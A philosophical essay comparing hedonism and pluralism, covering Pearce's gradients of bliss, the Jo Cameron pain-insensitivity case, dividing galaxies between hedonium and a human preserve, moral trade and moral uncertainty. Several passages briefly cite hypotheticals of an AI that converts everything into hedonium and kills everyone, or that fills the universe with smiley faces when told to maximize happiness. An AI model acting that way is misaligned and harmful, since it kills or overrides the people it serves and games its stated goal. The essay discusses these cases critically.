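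Moorhouse and MacAskill note that philosophers often count subjectivism as a weak form of realism, and Bostrom suspects that even someone who understood ethics perfectly might not know which side of the realism debate had won. For judging extreme cases, it matters most whether our attitudes are evidence about value or make things valuable.

For a realist, people who judge the experience machine are trying to detect a fact about value. They may misinterpret their intuitions, and the intuitions themselves may be unreliable. If a habit or an evolved tendency would have produced the same judgment whatever the facts about value were, the judgment is not evidence of those facts, so realists have to take the debunking arguments seriously.

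According to Forethought's essay, if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. This supports Pearce's comparison with physics, because it gives realists some reason to expect that people would dislike the truth when they heard it. But it gives little support to hedonism in particular, since the correct view might be one that neither hedonists nor pluralists have thought of.

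### If value depends on what we care about

Subjectivists, by contrast, think a debunking explanation matters only if hearing it changes what a person wants. Suppose a woman knows that she came to care about having real friends because false ones once hurt her. If she understands Silverstein's explanation and still cares, then on a subjectivist view real friends are part of what is good by her standards, and there is no further fact for her to be wrong about.

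Pearce's comparison with physics is also much weaker for a subjectivist, because a theory of her values that conflicted with all her considered attitudes would be a bad description of them. But she can still make mistakes. She might reject the experience machine because she imagines a cold tank, or reject hedonium because she can't picture the pleasure. To know her real attitudes, she has to correct errors like these.

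A person who considers an extreme case may discover that she has no settled attitude toward it. Suppose she has bought bread from the same baker for thirty years, and he retires and leaves behind a machine that makes identical loaves. She might realize at once that she had gone there for the bread, or for the baker. Or she might find that she had never wanted one more than the other, because she had never had to choose.

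Alexander compares morality to riding a train where the Red Line and the Green Line share a track and then divide. He wants to follow both lines, which is easy until they divide. After that he feels awful whichever line he takes, because each leads him away from something he cares about. He says this is a problem only for subjectivists like himself, and that people who believe in independent moral facts should just do whatever is actually ethical.

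One reader objected that if Alexander had no moral system covering such cases, he should be indifferent to them rather than disgusted. Another answered that strong immediate reactions aren't the same as considered judgments. Someone can be disgusted by two futures and still not know, after careful thought, which is worse. This second view seems to better describe many people's feelings about hedonium. They are disgusted by it, but may not know how many friendships they would give up for it.

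A subjectivist could tell these situations apart by checking whether her judgment is stable. If she gives the same answer when someone rewords the case, fills in the details or reverses the starting point, her answer probably reflects what she cares about. Most people's judgments about the widower's false friends may well be stable in this way. If her answer keeps changing, her values may not determine an answer, and she will have to decide what to value from now on. In that case, neither hedonism nor pluralism correctly describes what she valued before.

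### Would reflection bring people together?

If people thought about these cases for much longer and with better information, they might come to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against inferring this from how much people agree now. People have done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles. People also have practical reasons to conform. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

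Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are more likely to agree about morality if realism is true, because everyone would be reasoning about the same facts. But people might not be moved to act on what they learned, or might choose not to learn it. If subjectivism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect agreement, because people have to choose how to reflect as well as what to believe. One person may give more weight to simplicity and end up a hedonist, while another gives more weight to her first reactions and ends up a pluralist, without either having made a mistake.

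Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one way in which reflection could lead to hedonism. Perhaps goodness is a property of certain experiences, and anyone who has such an experience becomes more likely to believe that it is good. Very different beings could then reach the same view from their own pleasures. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this idea but advise against being at all confident in it. Like Pearce's point about agony, it doesn't explain how anyone would learn that only experience is good.

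Moorhouse and MacAskill expect either very little agreement, even among humans, or agreement among many kinds of beings, including aliens and AI systems. Broad agreement would be much better evidence than any survey of humans, because it could include beings without our habits and history. If some aliens had evolved without friendship and had never enjoyed company, but came to think friendship good in itself once they understood it, that would be strong evidence for pluralism, because neither Silverstein's appeal to learned habits nor Crisp's appeal to hunter-gatherers could explain it. If the aliens saw no value in friendship, that would be weaker evidence for hedonism, since beings who had never had a friend might be poor judges of friendship's value.

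## Do gradients of bliss reconcile hedonism and pluralism?

So far the widower has had to choose between his friends and an implant. The British philosopher David Pearce thinks people could keep their friends and still have more pleasure than anyone has today. He proposes gradients of bliss, a form of life in which moods still rise and fall with events but never drop below a very high level. A hedonist would get an enormous increase in pleasure. A pluralist would apparently lose nothing, since people could still make friends, study and run their own lives.

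### Electrodes, drugs and genes

Pearce published the idea in 1995 in an online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which called for an end to suffering in every creature that can feel. He first thought this might be technically possible when he read about brain stimulation as a child. He told Raal that the options are electrodes, drugs and genes.

Electrodes in the brain might make people uniformly happy, but Pearce admits that most people find the idea repulsive, partly because it seems to make a mockery of human relationships and culture. A drug could do better if it permanently raised people's usual mood without requiring ever larger doses, but no such drug exists. The brain's opioid system, which Pearce considers the most important for mood, is also the one most associated with addiction, and he thinks this has held back research. He considers even a perfect drug a stopgap, because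 every new generation would have to take it from birth.

He prefers to change genes so that children are born with a higher hedonic set-point, the mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events. If the choir cheers the widower up for a year and he then drifts back to his old mood, the choir hasn't raised his set-point. Someone born with a higher set-point would return to a better mood.

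In Joy and Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview marking thirty years since the manifesto, Pearce says that suffering will probably last at least several more centuries, partly because many parents will go on having children without editing their genes.

### From −10 to +10, and from +70 to +100

Pearce describes today's moods as running from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral, and imagines replacing that range with one from +70 to +100. The numbers are only schematic. He says +70 would be orders of magnitude richer than our best experiences, whereas on an ordinary scale it would be seven times as good as +10.

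The simplest formula that fits his figures turns a mood of m into 85 + 1.5m. A lonely evening at −4 becomes 79, and a good rehearsal at +6 becomes 94. The widower still feels better at the rehearsal, by 15 points instead of 10, so he can still tell from his moods which evenings suit him. If he puts his hand on a hot stove, a sudden drop from 90 to 72 could make him pull it away. His tastes could survive too. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, an article about a group inspired by Pearce, quotes Pearce as saying that people could go on preferring Mozart to Morrissey.

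The formula keeps any two evenings in the same order, but it would lead a hedonist to advise people to take smaller risks of death. Suppose an operation would raise the widower's average mood from +2 to +6 for the rest of his life if he survived. Counting only his own pleasure, and counting death as zero, he should accept up to a two-thirds chance of dying. On the new scale, the operation would raise his average from 88 to 94, and he should accept a risk of only about 6%, because he would have far more pleasure to lose than to gain.

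As a negative utilitarian, Pearce cares most about ending suffering, which a range from 0 to +10 would already do. He argues for a higher range partly because boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life isn't better are also forms of suffering.

### How much of a person's mood is genetic?

Pearce often speaks of "recalibrating the hedonic treadmill". The blogger reductholism points out in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* that this phrase conflates two ideas. The hedonic treadmill is the process by which people get used to good and bad events. Set-point theory is the claim that genes largely determine the level of happiness people return to. People might adapt to nearly everything even if upbringing, rather than genes, determined that level.

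Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers estimate it for well-being by comparing identical twins with other relatives. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, found 30 such studies, with estimates ranging from 0 to 64%. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* gives Bartels's average as 36%, and reports an average of 40% from a separate analysis of more than 30,000 twins in seven countries. It adds that no single figure is correct, because heritability varies with culture, age and the kind of well-being measured. Genes seem to matter more for stability, and account for most of the tendency of a person's well-being to stay the same over the years.

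A heritable trait can still respond to other influences. In *Stability and Change in Genetic and Environmental Influences on Well-Being* (Haworth, Nelson and colleagues, 2016), 750 adolescent twins did exercises in kindness and gratitude, and their well-being improved. But the programme lasted only ten weeks, and Folk and Dunn's review found little evidence that performing random acts of kindness makes people happier.

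These studies give Pearce some support, since they suggest that genes affect how happy people usually are. But they only compare people between −10 and +10. Height is far more heritable than happiness, but that doesn't mean geneticists could produce a person twenty metres tall. Twin studies can't show whether any set of genes could give someone a set-point of +85.

### The woman who felt no pain

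Pearce wants scientists to study people who are unusually cheerful but not manic, to see what a happier population might be like. His favourite example is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, describe how she came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh burning. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and the researchers describe her as happy and optimistic. She often forgot words mid-sentence.

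The researchers traced this to two genetic differences. One is a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a missing stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Cameron had about 70% more anandamide in her blood than the four people she was compared with. Her son had inherited the missing stretch without the common variant, and he was only partly insensitive to pain.

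In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) then cut the same stretch of DNA out of human cells, and FAAH activity fell by about half. FAAH-OUT seems to help keep FAAH switched on. In Cameron's skin cells, more than a thousand other genes were unusually active or inactive. One of the overactive genes, BDNF, has known antidepressant effects. These results are good evidence that the missing DNA affects FAAH, but much weaker evidence about Cameron's mood, because the skin cells came from only her and four other women.

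Attempts to use the finding have gone badly. The Far Out Initiative, the group that Astral Codex Ten profiled, began in 2023 with the aim of reproducing Cameron's condition in adults and farm animals. The group abandoned that plan in *An Update* (2026), citing a drug that blocked FAAH and raised anandamide about tenfold, far more than in Cameron, but gave people with arthritis no useful relief. It also argued that her brain developed under altered chemistry from before birth, which no treatment in adulthood could repeat. The group published this while asking for money for a different approach, but the failure of the drug trials isn't in doubt. Mikaeili and colleagues also report that none of the many drugs that block FAAH has reached the clinic.

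There is also some doubt about whether the two differences explain Cameron's condition at all. Astral Codex Ten reports that a Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large store of genetic and medical data, and found a few other people with the same pattern, none of whom were unusually resistant to pain. The check was informal, but the result is a serious problem for the theory if it holds up. The common variant doesn't make people blissful by itself. *Medical Marijuana and Treatment Personalization* links it to differences in susceptibility to addiction, obesity and anxiety, and *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders* found no significant difference in anxiety or depression between drug users with and without it.

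Whatever the cause, Cameron's case shows that a person can live a full life with very little suffering, but not that anyone could live at +70. Contented and ecstatic people both score zero on a questionnaire that counts symptoms of depression.

### Why should a hedonist stop at gradients?

A classical hedonist, who wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, will welcome the new scale but ask why anyone should ever be at +79 when they could be at +100.

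Pearce replies that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad events. If an electrode rewarded the widower equally whatever happened, he would have no reason to mind that his kitchen was on fire. Natural selection would also work against creatures in constant ecstasy, whereas creatures with gradients of bliss could look after themselves and their part of the universe indefinitely. He adds that uniform bliss appeals to almost no one. People feel that the blissful thing made from their matter wouldn't be them, although Pearce isn't sure that this matters ethically.

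These reasons are practical. Somebody has to notice the fire, but it needn't be the person in bliss. Pearce believes that digital computers will never feel anything, and he told Joy that an unfeeling superintelligence could fill the world with hedonium without understanding what it was doing. Such a machine could presumably also put out fires. He also believes that only beings with feelings can discover what experiences are possible, so a hedonist might want to keep some intelligent explorers. But she would need just a few, and only until they had found the best experiences they were likely to find.

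The point about identity shouldn't move a classical hedonist either, since she counts pleasure the same no matter who feels it. Uniform bliss attracts hardly anyone, which explains why people won't choose it but doesn't show that choosing it would be a mistake. Pearce more or less concedes this when he says that classical utilitarians must work for gradients "for the foreseeable future".

Even while gradients remain necessary, a hedonist will want them as shallow as possible, and Pearce agrees that the dips needn't be deep. Suppose the widower can tell two moods apart only if they differ by at least half a point. He can then distinguish 41 moods within today's range. If engineers made him sensitive to differences of a hundredth of a point, they could fit 41 distinguishable moods between +99.6 and +100.

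| The widower's situation | Today | Pearce's range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The week after his wife's death | −9 | 71.5 | 99.62 |
| An evening alone | −4 | 79 | 99.72 |
| A good rehearsal | +6 | 94 | 99.92 |

All three columns rank his situations the same way. In the narrow range he could still learn from his moods and act on them, and he would never be more than half a point below the maximum. A hedonist who accepts everything Pearce says about intelligence should therefore prefer the last column.

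Pearce's own ethics may push him the same way. He accepts the label "lexical negative utilitarian", meaning he uses happiness to break ties between options with equal suffering. Once nobody suffers and nobody ever will, every option that keeps things that way is tied, so happiness decides between them. He says his view, unlike classical utilitarianism, doesn't oblige anyone to turn a blissful civilisation into hedonium. But if a superintelligence could do it painlessly and without frightening anyone, the tiebreaker seems to favour doing it. He could avoid this by dropping the tiebreaker and saying that once suffering has gone, people have no further moral duties.

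### Would anyone still grieve?

A pluralist can easily see that the raised set-point is better than the implant, because the widower still has real friends, understands the fugue for himself and decides how to spend his evenings. She may be more worried about the first row of the table, where he would feel better in the week after his wife's death than anyone now feels on the happiest day of their life.

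Cameron's life includes something like this case. Her first husband killed himself, and she was back at work the day after the funeral. She told an interviewer that horrible things happen, and that when you can no longer help one person you have to help everyone else. Her quick return to work doesn't prove she lacked a deep attachment to him, since plenty of people who do suffer also go back quickly. Astral Codex Ten describes her as a kind and patient teacher who gets on very well with her children and cries at sad films. Her story shows that affection can exist without much distress, but not whether her response to the death was right.

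Philosophers discuss this as fittingness. An emotion is fitting if its object deserves it, whether or not the emotion is useful. Fear of a spreading cancer is fitting and fear of a house spider isn't. It might seem that happiness should match how good a person's circumstances are, in which case both Pearce's scale and ordinary adaptation look like mistakes. For example, the widower enjoys the choir less in its third year than in its first, though it is just as good.

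Gregory (2026) defends adaptation in *Take in Your Hen*. He starts from the fact that there is a limit to how happy a person can be, but no limit to how good things can get. If happiness had to be proportional to goodness, nobody should ever be happy, because any actual life is only a negligible fraction as good as the best imaginable one.

Gregory concludes that the level of goodness at which people should be maximally happy has to move with their circumstances. If it were fixed at the level of a brilliant paradise, hardly any happiness would ever be fitting. If it were fixed at the level of a fourteenth-century labourer's life, almost everyone today should be close to maximally happy, and should hardly care when their love lives or football teams go wrong. Clean water might deserve great joy when it first arrives in a village and much less once it is normal, because people have to get used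 to one good thing to have room to respond to the next.

This lets Pearce answer the objection that a choir rehearsal isn't good enough to deserve a mood of +94. If Gregory is right, there is no fixed level of happiness that a rehearsal deserves.

But Gregory's argument also counts against Pearce. Gregory lets the standard change because people's lives and prospects change, whereas a genetic engineer would raise the widower's mood without changing his circumstances. Gregory also objects to standards that make people insensitive to real changes in fortune, and Pearce's proposal would have a similar result. Measured against the most he could feel, the widower is now 60% happy at a good rehearsal. On Pearce's scale he would be 94% happy there and about 72% happy just after his wife's death. In the narrow range he would be more than 99% happy in both situations, which would make him almost completely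 insensitive to the difference. So narrowing the range, which a hedonist should want next, would make the fitting-emotion objection much stronger.

Gregory thinks sadness about bad things should fade in the same way as joy about good ones, but the person in his example is sad about arthritis for a time. Pearce would remove that period of sadness too. Gregory suggests similar reasoning may apply to grief but leaves this for later work.

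The pluralist's answer may depend on what she thinks grief is. If its purpose is to register a loss, a fall from 94 to 71.5 might do that as well as a fall from +6 to −9, much as a thermometer works as well in kelvin, which has no negative temperatures, as in Celsius. But grief also involves wishing that the person hadn't died. The widower could wish this and still enjoy how he felt overall, as people do when they weep happily at an opera. It is less clear whether his wish would still be grief. Many people would think his wife's death deserved some unpleasant feeling, not just less bliss.

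The widower's attachment is better tested by whether he would cross town in the rain to sit with the tenor if he fell ill, and whether he would refuse a cheerful replacement for him. He could do both on Pearce's scale, because his actions depend on how his options compare and on what he cares about. If he still made sacrifices for particular people, a pluralist who values friendship should probably accept that he had friends, even if she thought he mourned them too lightly.

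Knowledge might be at greater risk. Pearce says that the more pleasant an experience is, the more meaningful it seems, and he expects a blissful world to be full of meaning. This would worry a pluralist, because if a trivial remark and a great theorem both seemed overwhelmingly significant, people might find it hard to tell which one was important.

### Who could accept it, and for how long?

Nearly everyone could accept the early steps. Hedonists would favor relieving depression and chronic pain because it increases pleasure, and pluralists would favor it because it also makes people better able to enjoy their friends and work. A pluralist who values freedom would object to forcing the change on parents, and a hedonist can object too, because compulsion would cause misery and resistance.

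If engineers could later raise everyone's set-point to something like +85, a pluralist who multiplies pleasure by other goods should welcome this. Under the formula √(HG), quadrupling pleasure while leaving friendship and knowledge unchanged would double the score she gives a life. The score would also rise for a pluralist who adds the goods together. The only pluralists with a strong reason to refuse would be those who think a good life must include some painful grief.

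A pluralist who wants to keep real grief could compromise more easily with a classical hedonist than with Pearce. Suppose everyone normally lived at +90 but spent one day in a hundred at −10, when something terrible had happened. Allowing this grief would lower the average by only one point, to 89, so the classical hedonist could accept it. Pearce could not, because it would keep suffering in the world for the sake of something else.

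The classical hedonist, however, agrees only while intelligent beings with varied moods are the best available source of pleasure. Once machines could maintain a world of uniform bliss, or produce more pleasure from the same resources without people, she would have to call the gradients a waste. A pluralist who adds up different values might agree with her if producing pleasure directly were efficient enough. A follower of Mill who thought that the best pleasures require real thinking might want to keep the gradients permanently if that thinking depended on them.

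Pearce also expects people to go beyond +100 and choose ever higher settings. He told Joy that raising set-points needn't change anyone's values or relationships, but added that this was the "homely story" he tells a conservative audience. When Joy asked whether human-like minds have any place in the future, he said no. He also told Raal that he sees nothing wrong with an experience machine once people have dealt with the world's real problems. So gradients of bliss leave room for real friendship and knowledge without guaranteeing either. A pluralist who accepted the raised set-point would still need some way to keep her descendants from replacing these goods with whatever they found more pleasant.

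## Could one future satisfy both hedonists and pluralists?

Hedonists and pluralists could agree on what to do with the universe without agreeing on what is good. They could divide its resources, so that hedonium fills one region and people with friends and projects live in another. Or they could create beings who have both enormous pleasure and the goods on the pluralist's list.

### A galaxy for the pluralists

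Bostrom proposed dividing up the galaxies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If an AI worked out that morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, it might turn everything within reach into hedonium and kill everyone in the process. Bostrom would rather it left "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where people and animals could thrive for billions of years, and still turned a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes and criticises this passage.

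Pearce describes a similar compromise, in which hedonium fills the universe except for a "negligible island" of minds living on gradients of bliss. He thinks most people who refuse to become hedonium themselves wouldn't object, because they wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon. Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine giving the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and some region around it, and optimizing the rest for whatever people decide is valuable. They also suggest dividing the rest among different values, which might help if hedonists can't agree on what hedonium should be like.

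How well a division works depends on how quickly each side's value grows with resources. Suppose 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and the hedonist's value is proportional to the number she gets. The pluralist thinks hedonium is worthless. If the pluralist's value levels off, let it be g/(g + 0.01), where g is the number of galaxies she gets. The table shows how much of their maximum value each reaches.

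| Galaxies for the pluralist | Hedonist | Pluralist whose value levels off | Pluralist whose value is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 99.999999995% | 99% | 0.000000005% |
| 10 billion | 50% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 20 billion | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |

If the value a pluralist sees in more resources levels off, giving the pluralist one galaxy and the hedonist the rest gives both nearly everything they want. If value is proportional to resources for both of them, each loses exactly what the other gains.

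*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* makes a similar calculation about humans and digital minds that can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. Giving the digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90% as good from an ordinary human perspective.

But the same paper gives a reason to doubt that value levels off for every pluralist. Digital minds might form more, deeper and much longer-lasting friendships than humans can, and pursue ever more elaborate achievements. One galaxy may be enough for a pluralist who wants humanity to flourish, but not for one who wants as much friendship as possible.

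### Is a tiny fraction a small loss?

Haggstrom thinks the percentages are misleading. Saving the Milky Way from hedonium changes only what happens in the Milky Way, so he considers the other galaxies irrelevant. He supposes, using invented figures, that the preserve holds 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares citing the percentages to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that someone who chose it could claim to place great weight on morality.

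He is right about a hedonist who already controls everything, since by her standards a galaxy is a vast amount to give away. But she may have reason to give one up if she gets something in return. Suppose that without an agreement she has a one in a million chance of losing all 20 billion galaxies in a war with the pluralists. Her expected loss is then 20,000 galaxies, so she should gladly give up one to remove the risk. Baum and Owe think avoiding such a war is one of the main attractions of a division.

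### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) studies agreements that are possible because people have different moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. She gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Such a deal has to be better for both sides than the default, meaning what would happen without a deal.

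Hedonists and pluralists could trade because they care about different features of the same resources. A hedonist has no reason to prefer nearby stars to equally useful distant ones, but a pluralist may be attached to the sun and the Earth. She might give up thousands of remote galaxies to keep them, so hedonists could end up with most of the universe even if they began with a small part of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people may differ in how soon they want resources and how much risk they will accept.

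People already make some deals like this. In 1987, for example, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon (Pelc 2025, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*). Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans about trades over party politics and abortion, such as two opponents agreeing to send their donations to a neutral charity instead. Large majorities were open to the idea, but people with stronger views were less willing. Their main worry was that the other side wouldn't keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as goods for sale. The reluctance of people with stronger views is slightly discouraging, since the people bargaining over galaxies would probably have strong views.

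### Beings who are both blissful and wise

If value on each view is proportional to resources, dividing the galaxies between hedonists and pluralists can't satisfy both, but combining what they want might. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that hedonists could join with pluralists who care mainly about wisdom to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. They call this a "hybrid good" because the same resources produce value on both views.

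Suppose that using every galaxy for such beings would give the hedonist a fraction *a* of her maximum and the pluralist a fraction *b* of hers. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, combining is better for both than some ways of dividing the galaxies. For example, if *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.8, the hedonist would need 70% of the galaxies to do as well from a split, leaving the pluralist only 30%. If *a* + *b* is less than 1, some split is better for both than combining. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.9, both would prefer a split that gives the hedonist 5% of the galaxies and the pluralist 95%.

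In the worked example with efficient direct production, the multiplying pluralist's favourite allocation kept about two thirds of the maximum pleasure, so a is about 2/3 and b is 1. This looks promising, but the example lets her count pleasure anywhere in the world. If she counts pleasure only in lives that also contain friendship and knowledge, the result depends on how efficiently all three can be combined in one life.

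Making minds wise as well as happy could greatly reduce the total pleasure. In the euphoric digital minds that Bostrom described, wisdom might only use up resources that could have gone into more euphoria. If a wise mind uses 100 times as many resources as a simple one that feels just as good, then a is 0.01.

The hedonist's loss could also be small, depending on which size of mind produces the most well-being per unit of resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers two possibilities. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would be best. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. A giant mind might already have most of what it needs to be wise, so a hedonist might lose little by adding the rest. If wisdom made the mind use 10% more resources, the same resources would produce about 91% as much well-being, so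 a would be about 0.91. Nobody knows which possibility is right, and a pluralist with a longer list of values would also want the giant minds to have friends.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that combining the two kinds of value will work well when each grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Each theory's best use of resources is probably very specific, so an arrangement that suits both may fall far short of the best on either theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that people with similar values can have less to gain from each other than people with different values. If two hedonists disagree about which kind of ecstasy is best, one mind may be unable to feel both kinds at once. But one of those hedonists and someone who values wisdom might both be satisfied with a mind that is ecstatic and wise.

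Combined beings needn't be human, so a pluralist who wants humanity to survive may still ask for a preserve. Baum and Owe prefer to keep optimized beings apart from humanity, because they think Earth wouldn't really be preserved if those beings lived among us.

### When hedonium is worse than nothing

The division into galaxies was based on the assumption that the pluralist considers hedonium neither good nor bad. Some pluralists may think it is bad, perhaps because they find it degrading. Suppose one of them values the preserve at 1 and each galaxy of hedonium at minus one ten-billionth. Twenty billion such galaxies would have a value of −2, so she would consider the divided universe worse than an empty one.

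Pearce's example of a rock on the moon does little to show that one future could satisfy both groups. Someone may not mind one converted rock because she can't see why it matters, but still object when she learns that hedonists want to convert nearly everything. She might accept the division if hedonists would otherwise take the Milky Way too, but she would rather offer them something in exchange for leaving other galaxies empty or filling them with blissful and wise beings.

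That willingness to pay means a hedonist could announce plans for more hedonium than she intended to make, just to be paid to stop. Such deals therefore need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence about what the other person would have done without the deal. Inspectors can't check that as easily as they can count galaxies.

Open threats are more dangerous. Because hedonists and pluralists both think suffering is bad, someone who cared about neither theory could demand their resources by threatening to create a great deal of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. If resources spent on creating suffering do 100 times as much harm as the same resources spent on creating pleasure do good, the suffering from 1% of resources would outweigh the pleasure from the other 99%.

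### Who decides, and when?

If hedonists already control all the galaxies, pluralists have nothing to offer, so hedonists would get nothing in return for leaving them a preserve. If pluralists are in the majority, they could ban hedonium, even in galaxies they have no use for. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that power might be so concentrated that one of the theories has no supporters among the people making the decisions.

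A pluralist may also be easier to satisfy early on, when she wants a safe home for her community far more than anything else and would trade a distant galaxy for it. Once she is rich enough to have that home anyway, her remaining wishes may grow in proportion to resources, and hedonists will find her much harder to satisfy.

Hedonists and pluralists may also have nothing left to bargain over. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that whoever reaches other star systems first might keep them. Dividing the systems equally among everyone alive would prevent this, but if people couldn't easily trade, many systems would go to owners with no use for them.

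Even a fair agreement might not last, because once hedonium fills the other galaxies, hedonists have a reason to take the preserve too. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, people should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that very advanced AI could make contracts unbreakable. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and would design their successors to want the same. Hedonium couldn't uphold the agreement if it had nothing but euphoria, so hedonists would have to use some resources for minds that could.

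### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

A single person who is unsure which theory is right faces a similar choice. Suppose she assigns 50% probability to each of hedonism and levelling-off pluralism. On each theory, she scores an empty universe at 0 and the best possible one at 1. Filling the whole universe with hedonium has an expected score of 0.5. Filling all of it except the Milky Way scores about 0.995, because that outcome is nearly perfect on both theories. She should keep the preserve even if she is 99% sure of hedonism.

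But the answer may change completely if she chooses another scale. Suppose she counts every happy being as worth 1 if hedonism is true, and every thriving being in the preserve as worth 1 if pluralism is true. On Haggstrom's figures, the preserve reduces total value by about 10⁴⁵ if hedonism is true and adds only 10²⁴ if pluralism is true. To maximize expected value, she should then choose hedonium everywhere, even if she is almost certain that hedonism is false, unless she thinks its probability is below about one in 10²¹.

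A pluralist can do the same in reverse by saying that one friendship is worth 10³⁰ times as much as a happy being's pleasure. As Forethought explains, multiplying all of a theory's values by the same number doesn't change which options rank highest, so nothing in the theory determines how its units compare with another theory's.

Forethought objects to scoring the best possible universe at 1 on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a theory whose value is proportional to resources, the best possible future became over a billion times better. Keeping its score at 1 would have meant giving each galaxy less than a billionth of its previous weight, which seems absurd. Forethought tentatively favours methods that give larger stakes to theories with no upper limit on value.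 These methods would give proportional hedonism more influence than a pluralism whose value levels off, but they could also give more influence to a pluralism without a limit.

She might instead imagine the theories trading, each starting with resources in proportion to her confidence in it. If she had 10% confidence in pluralism, she would give it 2 billion galaxies, far more than a preserve requires. But Ord notes that moral uncertainty has no equivalent of the default in a real trade, so she would have to decide what each theory started with.

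Combined beings can be the better choice if both theories are proportional and she scores each one's best universe at 1. Suppose these beings achieve two thirds of the maximum on hedonism and all of it on pluralism. If p is her probability for hedonism, their expected score is 1 − p/3, while hedonium everywhere has an expected score of p. She should prefer the combined beings unless she is more than 75% confident in hedonism.

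A hedonist may also be unsure whether hedonium would feel good. Baum and Owe mention an AI told to maximize happiness that instead filled the universe with smiley faces. If hedonium turned out to feel nothing, a preserve would still contain some pleasure, provided the AI had left it alone. So even a convinced hedonist has a reason to keep a preserve until she knows that hedonium feels good. She also has a reason to wait before converting distant galaxies, as long as nobody else claims them in the meantime.
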